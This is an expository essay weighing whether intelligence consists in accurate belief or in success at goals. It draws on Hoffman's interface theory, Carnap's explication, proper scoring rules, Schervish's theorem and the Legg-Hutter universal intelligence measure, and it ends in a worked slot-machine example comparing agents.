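# Intelligence as Accurate Belief, and the Objection That Useful Representations Can Beat Accurate Ones

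## The claim, the objection and the terms they use

Researchers in psychology, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed many definitions of intelligence and agree on none. One family of definitions says that a system is intelligent to the degree that its beliefs or predictions about the world are accurate. A rival family ties intelligence to success. Its best-known member, from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) objects that accounts based on success leave out the internal organisation that makes a success intelligent rather than lucky.

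The accuracy view is appealing because accurate predictions help an animal act successfully. A lion's nerves and muscles take time to respond, so it has to leap at the place where an antelope is about to be, and it will eat better if it predicts that place more accurately. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (Sritriratanarak and Garcia, 2023) builds this idea into one component of its definition. Under that definition, if two systems are otherwise alike, the better logical reasoner is the one whose internal model of the world scores higher on correct causal relationships minus incorrect ones.

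The main objection starts from how agents are produced. Evolution keeps the organisms that reproduce, engineers keep the AI systems that do well in training, and neither process has to compare beliefs with facts. Selection removes a false belief only if it leads to worse results, and if a distorted picture of the world brings better results than an accurate one, selection will favour the distortion. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues think human perception arose this way. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* gives the example of a symmetrical face, which codes for reproductive potential. It then extends the point to everything people see, treating space, time and physical objects as compressed codes for what matters to reproduction. A theorem known as "fitness beats truth" formally supports this view.

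### Two cases that pull the criteria apart

In 1994 the philosopher Galen Strawson described an imaginary race, the Weather Watchers. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), a blog post on theories of desire, quotes his description of them as sentient, intelligent, rooted to the ground and profoundly interested in the local weather. They have beliefs and desires but do not act on them. Strawson was concerned with desire, and Milligan explains in *Whimsical Desires* that he wanted to separate having a desire from having a disposition to act, where acting means overt public behaviour.

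Suppose one Watcher is nearly always close to certain about tomorrow's weather, and nearly always right. On the accuracy view it is highly intelligent, at least about weather, but on the success view it has no achievements to count, because it attempts nothing. Strawson calls his creatures intelligent without arguing for it, and few readers are likely to object, so it seems that something can be intelligent in the ordinary sense without ever acting.

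The second case is a real animal, the tick, as famously described by the biologist Jakob von Uexküll. A tick waits on a plant until it detects butyric acid, a chemical that mammals give off. Then it lets go and often lands on a mammal, whose blood it feeds on. If it misses, it has a long climb back up. The tick cannot tell a deer from a dog and has no concept of a forest, yet ticks feed and breed. The tick does well when judged by success in its own surroundings, even though it has hardly any beliefs to assess for accuracy.

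The tick is weaker evidence for the objection than it seems. It makes its one discrimination fairly reliably, and it would eat more often if it could locate the animal more exactly by smell, so accuracy is useful even here. Legg and Hutter would not rate it highly either, because they require success in a wide range of environments and the tick can do only one thing. The two cases show only that a system can have a great deal of one quality and very little of the other.

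*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides intelligent work into prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (bringing about chosen outcomes). The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than almost any individual can. Stockfish, a chess program, steers the board towards checkmate whatever a human opponent tries. Each does one kind of work very well in a narrow domain, yet they have almost nothing in common internally.

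### Credence, posterior and accuracy

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The term can be used for people, animals and machines alike. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an AI system's belief as a probabilistic statement derived from the system's internal model, and adds that there is in principle no reason to expect the model to match reality. A system can therefore act on beliefs that are wrong.

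Bayes' rule tells an agent how to change its credences when it observes something. If H is a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the credence in H before the observation, P(E | H) is the probability of seeing E if H holds, and P(E) is the overall probability of seeing E. The result, P(H | E), is the *posterior*, the credence the agent should hold in H after updating on E.

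Suppose that on the Watchers' planet rain falls on 30 days in 100. A ring appears around the moon on 80% of the evenings before a rainy day and on 20% of the evenings before a dry day. In 100 typical evenings, 30 come before a rainy day, and 24 of those have a ring. The other 70 come before a dry day, and 14 of those have a ring. Rain follows 24 of the 38 evenings with a ring, so a Watcher who sees the ring should raise its credence in rain from 0.30 to 24/38, or about 0.63.

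If the next day is dry, the Watcher made no mistake, because it held the credence that its evidence supported and the less likely outcome occurred. A neighbour who had said 0.05 on a whim would have come closer that day but would do worse over a hundred such evenings. *Accuracy* is how closely beliefs or predictions match the facts. Comparing two forecasters requires stating a score and applying it over many predictions. For probabilities, the usual score is a proper scoring rule, whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true credences.

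### Representation, payoff and fitness

No agent tracks every state of the world separately. A *representation* is an internal state that stands for states of the world. Formally, it is a mapping that sorts those states into groups. The preprint *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy world with four possible states. There are fifteen ways to group them, from one group containing all four states to four groups of one state each, and each grouping is a possible representation. The tick sorts the world into two groups, mammal smell and no mammal smell.

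*Payoff* is the value to an agent of taking an action in a given state of the world. In the toy world, an agent earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Fitness* is payoff measured in expected reproductive success. In *Interfacing consciousness*, fitness payoffs depend on the state of the world, the kind of agent, the agent's condition and the available actions. A carcass is worth a lot to a hungry vulture, little to the same vulture after its meal and nothing to a rabbit. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues insist that a payoff on a task implies nothing about reproduction without a separate model connecting the two.

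Suppose an animal needs moderately salty water, suffers when there is too little salt or too much, and can sort water into only two groups. It could put low salt in one group and medium and high salt in the other. This loses detail but preserves the order, since all the water in the second group is saltier than all the water in the first. Or it could put medium salt in one group and low and high salt in the other. This breaks the order, because the second group contains both ends of the scale but not the middle. It is still far more useful to the animal, which can stay where the water suits it and leave where it does not.

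The order-keeping grouping is *veridical*, meaning that it preserves the real structure of the part of the world it covers, even though it leaves much out. The useful grouping is a *fitness-tuned representation*, which groups world states by the payoffs they offer rather than by their own structure. Vision scientists often use "veridical" more loosely. *Interface theory of perception*, a paper by Hoffman and his colleagues, quotes Stephen Palmer's definition of veridical perception as perception consistent with the actual state of affairs in the environment, and his view that vision nearly always meets this standard. It also quotes Zygmunt Pizlo and his collaborators, who say that cognition without veridicality would be like physics without the conservation laws.

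### Incomplete is not inaccurate

A representation can be incomplete without being inaccurate. A street map that leaves out the trees won't mislead a traveller, but one that puts the bridge half a mile upstream will. *Mishaps, errors, and cognitive experiences* makes a related distinction between a replica, which duplicates its original in every respect, and a representation, which covers only those aspects of the environment that may matter to the perceiver. Brains and computers are much smaller than the world, so all their representations are incomplete. If the objection were only that representations are incomplete, it would be compatible with the accuracy view.

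The distinction is easy to draw for maps because they have conventions. Readers know that a blank patch on a street map does not mean "no trees here". Nerve cells have no such conventions. Suppose a cell in the salt-seeking animal fires when the water has either too little salt or too much. If its firing means "the salt is low", it is false when the water has too much salt, but if it means "this water is bad for me", it is true in both conditions. Firing in both conditions does not by itself settle which meaning is correct.

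Hoffman's critics make this point. A 2019 post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports follows the philosopher Jonathan Cohen in arguing that nobody can judge whether a perceptual state is accurate without first specifying its content. Hoffman and his co-authors disagree because information theory can measure whether a channel passes messages faithfully while ignoring what they mean. This reply seems too quick, since a telephone line can carry a lie without distortion. Comparing structure, such as the order of salt levels, avoids some of the difficulty, which is a reason to define "veridical" in terms of structure. But the critics can still answer that a perception may be true of its own subject matter ("bad for me") while scrambling the order of something else.

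The objection has a mild and a strong version. In the mild version, an agent does best by leaving out whatever its tasks do not require. In the strong version, it does best with a picture that puts the bridge in the wrong place. Only the strong version counts against the idea that intelligence consists in accurate belief, and an example of the mild version does not establish the strong one.

### Believing well and doing well

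Philosophers and psychologists standardly call the two kinds of merit at issue *epistemic rationality* and *instrumental rationality*. *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, defines the first as systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs and the second as systematically achieving one's values. Probability theory sets the standard for epistemic rationality, and decision theory sets it for instrumental rationality. Probability theory forbids, for instance, a higher credence in "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" than in "Bill plays jazz", since the first statement can't be true unless the second is.

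Accurate beliefs are usually more useful than false ones. In the essay's example, someone who wrongly believes there is a bookcase by the wall will walk over for a book and come back without one. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses Aesop's fox, who fails to reach some grapes and decides that they were sour. If he keeps believing this and later turns down an easy chance to get them, he misses a meal because of his false belief. Defenders of the objection can accept all such cases, because they need only hold that in other cases, perhaps important ones, the false belief is more useful.

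The word "systematically" matters in both definitions because a single success can be luck. A gambler who bets his savings on a hunch and wins has achieved his ends, but his method would not achieve them in general. Similarly, one lucky success from a distorted belief is weak evidence for the objection, which depends on distortions that reliably help.

### How one definition can be better than another

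Even if this dispute is only over a word, some definitions can serve an inquiry much better than others, including where no definition is true. *What Do We Mean By "Rationality"?* says roughly that its own topic is a matter of word choice, since choosing what a word means changes nothing in the world, and a reader who dislikes "rational" may substitute the nonsense word "foozal" throughout. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out how to compare definitions by how well they serve an inquiry.

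Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, quotes Carnap's view that asking whether a proposed explicatum is right or wrong "makes no good sense". Carnap asks instead whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *D. Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, illustrates the procedure with the everyday word "confirm", in which Carnap distinguished two senses. Evidence confirms a hypothesis incrementally if it raises the hypothesis's probability, and absolutely if it raises that probability above some threshold. For example, a ring around the moon raises the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.63, so it confirms rain incrementally, but with a threshold of 0.9 it does not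 confirm rain absolutely. Mixing the two senses had led to paradoxes.

Carnap proposed four tests for an explicatum, each a matter of degree:

- **Similarity to ordinary use.** The new concept should fit most cases where people used the old one. Chen's example of a failure is to define intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple and has nothing to do with intelligence.
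- **Exactness.** The rules for using the concept should be precise. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, rules out definitions of intelligence in terms of "mind", "thinking" or "wisdom" unless someone defines those first, which is no easier.
- **Fruitfulness.** The concept should support many general statements, such as empirical laws. Biologists stopped counting whales as fish, against common usage, because the narrower concept did more for biology.
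- **Simplicity.** This matters least, and mainly breaks ties.

The tests can conflict, as the whale example shows. Wang expects any final choice of definition to be a compromise, with researchers weighting the tests differently, but he denies that this makes all definitions equally good.

Chen applies the tests to six definitions of intelligence. Those based on prediction do well on explanatory power and testability, but Chen finds that they fail to explain how predictions lead to behaviour and benefit. He therefore defines intelligence as the ability both to make accurate predictions and to benefit from them, and in doing so concedes a good part of the objection. Carnap concluded that the word "probability" covered two separate ideas, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and that no broader concept included both. "Intelligence" may likewise cover two separate ideas, knowing how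 things stand and getting things done.

Peter Strawson complained that explication changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear once the language improves. Strawson's complaint still applies to someone who defines intelligence as accuracy and then announces that an accurate machine is intelligent, because that person has reported only that the machine is accurate.

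Sritriratanarak and Garcia say that, as far as they know, neither experiment nor formal proof can verify a definition. Evidence can still help us choose between definitions by showing how fruitful each one is. If accurate agents generally succeed, a concept of intelligence built on accuracy will support many generalisations about what intelligent systems can do. The more often distorted representations outperform accurate ones, the fewer of those generalisations will hold.

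## Intelligence measured by the accuracy of beliefs

Tjøstheim and Stephens (2022) argue in *Intelligence as Accurate Prediction* that what people call intelligence in nature is approximately the ability to make accurate predictions. General intelligence also depends on how well an animal can detach a prediction from the setting where it learned it, use it somewhere new, and try out changes in its head before making them in the world.

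On this account, accuracy combines *trueness* and *precision*. A predator that expects prey at a watering hole makes a true prediction if prey turns up. The prediction is also precise if the predator expected antelope rather than zebra, and expected them in the morning.

Their argument is evolutionary. Moving muscles takes more energy than activating neurons, so an animal that can foresee which route is blocked saves the effort of trying them all. How much foresight helps depends on the surroundings. Bacteria at hydrothermal vents on the ocean floor have plenty of food and few obstacles, so they would gain little from it. Foresight helps a predator much more when its prey dodges, because the prey keeps evolving to be harder to predict.

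An animal can be highly intelligent without its intelligence being very general. *Portia*, a jumping spider with a brain that fits on a pinhead, invades other spiders' webs and plucks the threads, adjusting the rhythm until the resident calms down. It also plans detours to prey it can no longer see. There is hardly any evidence that it learns, so Tjøstheim and Stephens call it highly intelligent for a spider but not very general. They also compare town finches with country finches. Both predict their own surroundings well, but in one experiment the town birds were better at solving problems and at unlearning a rule that had stopped working.

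This argument shows that accurate prediction helps animals survive, but not that intelligence consists in it. It also makes accuracy valuable because of its results, so it would favour a less accurate prediction wherever one served the animal better. Tjøstheim and Stephens accept a mild case of this, in which a prediction loses precision by being general enough to apply in new settings. They cite research suggesting that memory's tendency to summarise is useful because it allows this generality. They also grant that an animal may foresee events but lack the skill to influence them. Chen's definition addresses this by including benefit as well as prediction.

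*Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025) develops the same view but makes the accuracy of a prediction depend on its usefulness for action. Taken literally, this would remove the dispute, since a useful falsehood would count as accurate. To be a rival to the success view, the accuracy view needs a measure of accuracy defined without reference to usefulness.

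### The distance between a model and the world

Sritriratanarak and Garcia offer such a measure as the first term of a longer formula. They describe both the world and a system's internal model of it as collections of four things: categories of object, actions, particular objects, and the relationships among these. If d is the weighted distance between the two collections, the quality of the system's knowledge is

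K = 1 / (1 + d).

A perfect model scores 1, a model at distance 1 scores 1/2, and a model at distance 3 scores 1/4. The other terms reward plans that bring the world close to a goal, speed in choosing those plans, and improvement with experience. Each term has its own weight, so someone who thinks intelligence is only accurate belief could set every weight except the first to zero.

The formula is hard to apply. Sritriratanarak and Garcia do not explain how to subtract one collection of objects from another, and they admit that they have not described how to measure the terms. Any measurement also depends on the examiner's incomplete knowledge of the world. If a chess machine found a link between chess and some distant branch of mathematics, an examiner who missed the link would mark the machine's model down. Sritriratanarak and Garcia also want a definition that an outsider can test from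 a system's behaviour alone, but K refers to something inside the system. In practice, an examiner has to ask the system questions and score its answers.

### Why a score must reward honesty

The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It* explains how an engineer might arrive at a good way to score predictions. Suppose the engineer rewards an AI in proportion to the number it assigned to the outcome that occurs. The AI will learn to assign huge numbers to every outcome. If the engineer then requires the numbers to add up to 100%, the AI will put all 100% on the outcome it thinks most likely.

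A linear score would give a Weather Watcher whose credence in rain is 0.8 the same incentive to exaggerate. If it reports 0.8, it scores 0.8 when it rains and 0.2 when it does not, so its expected score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it claims to be certain of rain, its expected score is 0.80. (The companion gives 0.64 for the honest report, which leaves out the 0.04 from dry days.)

The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The *Brier score* is a penalty, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The expected results for the Watcher are:

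| Reported chance of rain | Linear score (higher is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (honest) | 0.68 | −0.500 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | −0.545 | 0.17 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | minus infinity | 0.20 |

Under both the logarithmic and Brier scores, forecasters expect to score best by reporting their actual credence, whatever it is. If the credence is p and the report is x, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (x − p)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the forecaster cannot change it. The second is the added penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when x = p. The expected logarithmic score is p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x), which is also highest at x = p.

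Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) considers a score that adds up the absolute differences between credences and truth values. Suppose an urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and one is drawn at random. A person with credence 1/3 in each colour is off by 2/3 on the colour drawn and by 1/3 on each of the others, for a total error of 4/3. A person with credence 0 in every colour has a total error of only 1. The score therefore rates the second person as more accurate, even though the first has the chances exactly right and the second is sure that the ball will be none of the three colours.

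### Prediction as compression

The logarithmic score also links prediction to compression, the storing of data in fewer symbols. An ideal code gives shorter descriptions to outcomes the forecaster considers more likely. An outcome with forecast probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a probability of 1/8 takes three. The total length of the stored record is the forecaster's logarithmic score with the sign reversed and the units converted to bits.

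If rain has an independent 0.8 chance on each of a thousand days, a plain record of wet and dry days takes 1,000 bits. A code based on the correct forecast of 0.8 takes about 722 bits on average, and a code based on an overconfident forecast of 0.9 takes about 786, which is 64 more.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) says Marcus Hutter believes that learning to compress well leads to intelligence. Hutter also co-wrote the best-known definition of intelligence as success at achieving goals, so he evidently sees no conflict between the two ideas. The paper tests his belief on large language models, which are AI systems trained to predict text. It measures how many bits per character each model needs to encode external collections of text, and compares this with the model's average score on tests of knowledge and common sense, coding, and mathematics. Scores rise almost linearly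 as the number of bits falls.

In that comparison, "intelligence" means average test scores, which measure success at tasks. The result is therefore evidence that, among these models, more accurate text prediction goes with greater success at such tasks. Regularities like this make a concept fruitful in Carnap's sense, but this one cannot settle whether accurate prediction or task success should be called intelligence. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) reports that later studies found the same linear relationship across further series of models and subjects, but examines whether it extends to program code, which follows strict formal rules and allows no ambiguity.

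Some mathematical theories link intelligence to prediction for every possible mind. Solomonoff induction, an idealised forecasting method, uses all the computer programs that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, accepts that smarter people tend to predict better but questions whether the link holds far beyond human and animal life. Evidence from animals and present-day language models can't remove that doubt.

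### Two good scores can disagree

Measuring accuracy still requires choosing a score, because proper scores can rank the same two forecasters differently. Suppose it rains ten days in a row. A bold Watcher forecasts rain at 0.9 on nine of the days and at 0.01 on the tenth, while a cautious Watcher forecasts 0.65 every day. The bold Watcher does better on the Brier score, with an average penalty of 0.107 against the cautious Watcher's 0.123. But the cautious Watcher does better on the logarithmic score, averaging −0.431 against the bold Watcher's −0.555.

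Several authors have tried to show that one score is uniquely right. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It* favours the logarithmic score because it gives the same total however the questions are divided up. If a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.7 to a blue sky, and 0.9 to dry ground given a blue sky, the joint probability is 0.63, and ln 0.63 equals ln 0.7 + ln 0.9. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, Leitgeb and Pettigrew, and separately D'Agostino and Sinigaglia, start from other requirements and arrive at the Brier score. Each argument depends on its starting requirements, which someone who wants a score for a practical purpose may have no reason to accept.

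The choice of questions matters as much. *Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control* describes how the image-recognition network AlexNet learned to distinguish photographs with animals from those without. The network relied on the blurred background that appears when a photographer focuses on a nearby subject. It was accurate on one collection of pictures but failed on pictures where the blur and the animals did not occur together.

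### What scores have to do with decisions

The statistician Mark Schervish found an explanation for the disagreement between scores that also connects accuracy with usefulness. Levinstein introduces it with the example of Alice, who has to decide whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, her payoff is −1 in rain and −2 in dry weather. If she leaves it, her payoff is −4 in rain and 0 in dry weather. If her credence in rain is x, her expected payoff is x − 2 for taking it and −4x for leaving it, so she should take it when x is above 2/5.

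Alice loses at least 1 in rain whatever she does. Beyond this unavoidable loss, she loses 3 if she leaves the umbrella behind on a wet day and 2 if she carries it on a dry day. These are 3/5 and 2/5 of their total. The same pattern holds for every choice between two actions. If q is the credence at which the agent should switch, the loss is q times the total for a false alarm and 1 − q times the total for a miss.

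Now suppose that Alice does not know which decisions will turn on her credence. She might face a bet, a picnic or a long drive, each with its own threshold. Let m(q) stand for the importance of decisions with threshold q, which combines how likely she is to face them and how much they matter. If it rains, a credence of x leads her wrong in every decision whose threshold is x or higher. If it stays dry, it leads her wrong in every decision whose threshold is below x. Her expected losses are

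- if it rains: ∫ₓ¹ (1 − q) m(q) dq
- if it stays dry: ∫₀ˣ q m(q) dq.

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved that his method of comparing forecasters covers all proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. As Levinstein states the theorem, every pair of losses built this way is a proper score, and every proper score can be built this way, apart from some uninteresting exceptions. If m(q) is 2 everywhere, the loss when it rains is (1 − x)², the Brier penalty. If m(q) is 1/(q(1 − q)), that loss is −ln x, the logarithmic score with its sign reversed.

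The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1: its weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01. The logarithmic score therefore penalized the bold Watcher's forecast of 0.01 on a wet day much more heavily than the Brier score did. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked the identity numerically in a simulated forecasting game. Adding up the avoidable losses over all thresholds, with the logarithmic weights, reproduced each method's shortfall on the logarithmic score to four decimal places. For one method, both calculations gave 0.0891 bits per round.

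*Proper Calibeating* (2026) gives the equivalence in a more general form. A score is proper exactly when it equals the loss of some decision-maker who trusts the forecast and acts optimally on it. One direction of the proof is easy, because the decision can be which forecast to announce and the loss can be the score itself. Every proper score therefore corresponds to some decision problem, but that problem may be one that nobody ever faces.

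*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) warns that the continuous ranked probability score, a standard score for weather forecasts, builds in an assumption about how much harm different errors do. It may therefore give too little weight to the part of a forecast that matters for a particular decision, such as temperatures near freezing for a fruit grower worried about frost. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) reports that Hand showed a similar problem with the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of diagnostic classifiers in medicine, which averages over an undesirable range of views about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

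Schervish's result also limits the objection that useful representations beat accurate ones. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.8 in rain. Alice would do just as well with a credence of 0.99, since both are above 2/5 and she takes the umbrella either way. But she could not expect to do better with 0.99 in this or any other choice between two actions. An inaccurate credence often makes no difference to a single decision, but it lowers the expected payoff over many. Levinstein's version of the argument assumes that Alice maximises expected payoff, that neither her action nor her credence changes the chance of rain, and that she gets no direct benefit from holding a belief. A distorted belief can do better than an accurate one only where some assumption of this kind fails.

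### The case for the definition

An examiner can grade predictions without knowing what the forecaster wants. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It* makes this point by contrasting forecasters with two opposing generals, who may be equally skilled while trying to bring about opposite results. Judging how well either general has done requires knowing his aim. Forecasts of tomorrow's sky are all checked against the same sky, so the companion infers that good predictors tend to agree.

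Accurate beliefs also transfer between tasks. An animal that knows where the river is can go there to drink or to escape a fire, whereas a habit of walking to the river at noon only helps it drink. Levinstein's Alice values her credence in rain before she knows what she will need it for. This transferability is an advantage for a concept of intelligence because people usually expect an intelligent agent to cope with tasks that nobody prepared it for.

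But Schervish's theorem suggests that accuracy is independent of goals only in some comparisons. Under every strictly proper score, forecasters expect to do best by reporting their actual credences. All such scores also rank one forecaster above another if the first does at least as well at every threshold and better at some. They can give different rankings when each forecaster is better at some thresholds, as with the two Watchers. In their ten wet days, someone who acts at a credence of 0.4 would do better to follow the cautious Watcher, and someone who acts at 0.8 would do better to follow the bold one. To say which Watcher is more accurate overall, we have to decide which thresholds matter, and the natural way to decide is to look at what people want to do.

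Producing accurate predictions also involves goals. In the companion's example, a physicist who wants better predictions has to design experiments, and may find halfway through building the apparatus that it needs stronger magnets. One can score the resulting forecasts without considering the physicist's aims, but the physicist could not have produced them without planning.

### Trivial truths

Some accurate beliefs seem hardly worth having. Treanor's *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* describes two doors. Behind one is the exact distance in millimetres between two grains of sand, and behind the other is the fact that stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse under gravity. Any inquirer would open the second door. Since both propositions are true, many philosophers conclude that inquiry must aim at something more than truth, such as importance. The worry for intelligence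 is that someone who spent years surveying a beach would gain a far larger number of accurate beliefs than an astronomer without becoming more intelligent as a result.

Treanor thinks the argument rests on a counting mistake, in which the complexity of a sentence is confused with the complexity of the truth it expresses. Because the two sentences are short, each door seems to hide one truth of about the same size, but the truth about stars may contain much more. An inquirer who prefers the second door could then be choosing more truth. In the later *Perspectivalism About Knowledge and Error*, Treanor (2020) again traces the idea that some truths are worth more than others to a mistaken view of quantity.

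He is right that counting sentences is a poor measure. A survey of a million grains yields almost 500 billion true statements about the distances between pairs, yet they all follow from three million coordinates. Counting coordinates instead makes the surveyor's lead much smaller but may not eliminate it, because three million coordinates are still a lot of information and the astronomer's theory may not contain more.

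Levinstein's approach deals with the surveyor more directly. Most people are far more likely to act on a belief about rain than on a belief about whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, so the belief about rain counts for more in their overall score. This is the intuitively right answer, but it depends on weighting questions by the decisions people expect to face. Sritriratanarak and Garcia also have to choose weights, since their distance measure contains constants for the importance of different properties of the world, which the formula doesn't determine.

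A defender of the accuracy view can avoid some of this by testing how well people predict, instead of testing the beliefs they already hold. The surveyor formed beliefs about a million grains of sand by measuring them. On questions about things neither person has measured, those beliefs are no help outside the beach, while the astronomer can say something about stars that nobody has yet observed.

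### The encyclopedia

An encyclopedia contains more accurate statements than almost any person can remember, so measuring intelligence by the accuracy of stored information would rank it above most of its readers. Yet few people would call an encyclopedia intelligent. It may give the heights of a bridge and a lorry in separate entries, but it cannot infer whether the lorry will fit under the bridge.

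Under the definition that Tjøstheim and Stephens propose, an encyclopedia is not intelligent, because the definition concerns the ability to produce predictions and a book produces none. O'Reilly's *In search of a model for modeling intelligence* presents a related hypothesis, which its author has heard attributed to the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. It holds that intelligence comes from "runnable" models, which, unlike an encyclopedia, can simulate the consequences of an action before a system takes it. Richer models allow predictions that are more accurate and more contingent, meaning that they cover what would happen under different conditions.

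The encyclopedia is a harder case for Sritriratanarak and Garcia. They separate knowledge from reasoning, and hold that a system that infers correctly from false information has failed in knowledge, not in reasoning. But they also count the capacity to store knowledge as one of three components of intelligence, and say that any system with at least one component is at least partially intelligent. By that standard, the encyclopedia seems to qualify. They could accept this, since they regard intelligence as a matter of degree, but it fits badly with how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence".

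A look-up table is a harder case than an encyclopedia because it does answer questions. Sritriratanarak and Garcia note that if a task has few enough possible inputs, a table listing the best output for each will perform perfectly without any other intelligence. A table of the sums of all pairs of whole numbers below a million would have a trillion entries, all of them correct. On those questions, the table could not be distinguished by accuracy from a person who can add.

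One response is to require learning, as the later terms of their formula do, since a table does not improve with experience. But this would count against *Portia*, which seems to learn very little and which Tjøstheim and Stephens still regard as intelligent because it recombines inborn behaviours to deal with new prey. A better response is to change the questions. If the examiner asks for the sum of two seven-digit numbers, the table has no entry, but the person can add them as before. The accuracy view therefore has to measure accuracy on cases the system has not already stored, and the result will depend on how different the examiner makes them from the familiar ones.

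## Intelligence measured by success at goals

In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, ask whether a library would then be intelligent, which repeats the encyclopedia problem. They answer that an agent must also be able to use its knowledge effectively for some purpose. On the success view, accurate belief is a means, and an examiner measures what the agent achieves with it.

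Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Three features recur: intelligence belongs to an agent dealing with an environment, it has to do with succeeding at some goal, and it depends on adapting to different goals and environments. Legg and Hutter combined these features to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

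The collection supports this conclusion only loosely. Legg and Hutter do not count how many definitions have each feature, and some of the dictionaries emphasise understanding instead. Random House's definition, for instance, includes "aptitude in grasping truths, relationships, facts, meanings". The 18 definitions from AI researchers agree much more closely. Most refer to goals, problems or success, and none makes accurate belief the test of intelligence.

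One of the 18 comes from John McCarthy, a founder of the field, who called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". "Computational part" excludes some causes of success, such as the muscles that let a strong swimmer reach an island that a weak one can't. Belief belongs to the computational part, along with planning and choosing, and McCarthy gives it no special status.

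### The Legg-Hutter formula

Legg and Hutter express their definition mathematically, using an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a *reward*, a number for how good the agent's situation is. In their Two Coins Game, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land. It then observes the coins and receives a dollar if it guessed correctly. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy (rule for choosing actions) is always to guess one.

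The formula covers every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This applies Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Ordinary intelligence tests rely on the same principle. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated rule that also fits those four numbers and continues with 58.

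Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter can still rank some simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. An agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher, because this helps a little in almost every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and that no real computer could run, gets the highest possible score.

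Belief is essential to how AIXI works, although it does not appear in the formula. AIXI starts with a credence in each environment equal to that environment's weight, updates those credences on what it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the general result that maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence is the same as this kind of Bayesian optimality.

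Even AIXI can be wrong about a great deal. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never tries. Legg and Hutter describe a very complicated environment in which every action earns the maximum reward, so an agent there could misunderstand nearly everything and still score perfectly.

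### A better model with a lower score

An agent can have a better model than another agent but a lower score, as a small example shows. Suppose the only two environments are slot machines, each with two levers, and an agent plays ten rounds, earning 0.1 for each winning pull. On machine A, the left lever always pays and the right lever never does. On machine B, the left lever pays on odd rounds and the right lever on even rounds. Let the shortest descriptions of A and B be 3 bits and 5 bits long (real ones would be longer), so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32.

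The Fixed agent pulls the left lever every time and has no beliefs about either machine. To find out what each lever does on odd and even rounds, the Explorer begins with left, right, right, left. It can then predict every result on either machine, but it gives up two winning pulls in the process.

| Agent | Reward on A (weight 1/8) | Reward on B (weight 1/32) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
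| Fixed agent | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.141 |
| Explorer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| Bayesian agent | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.153 |

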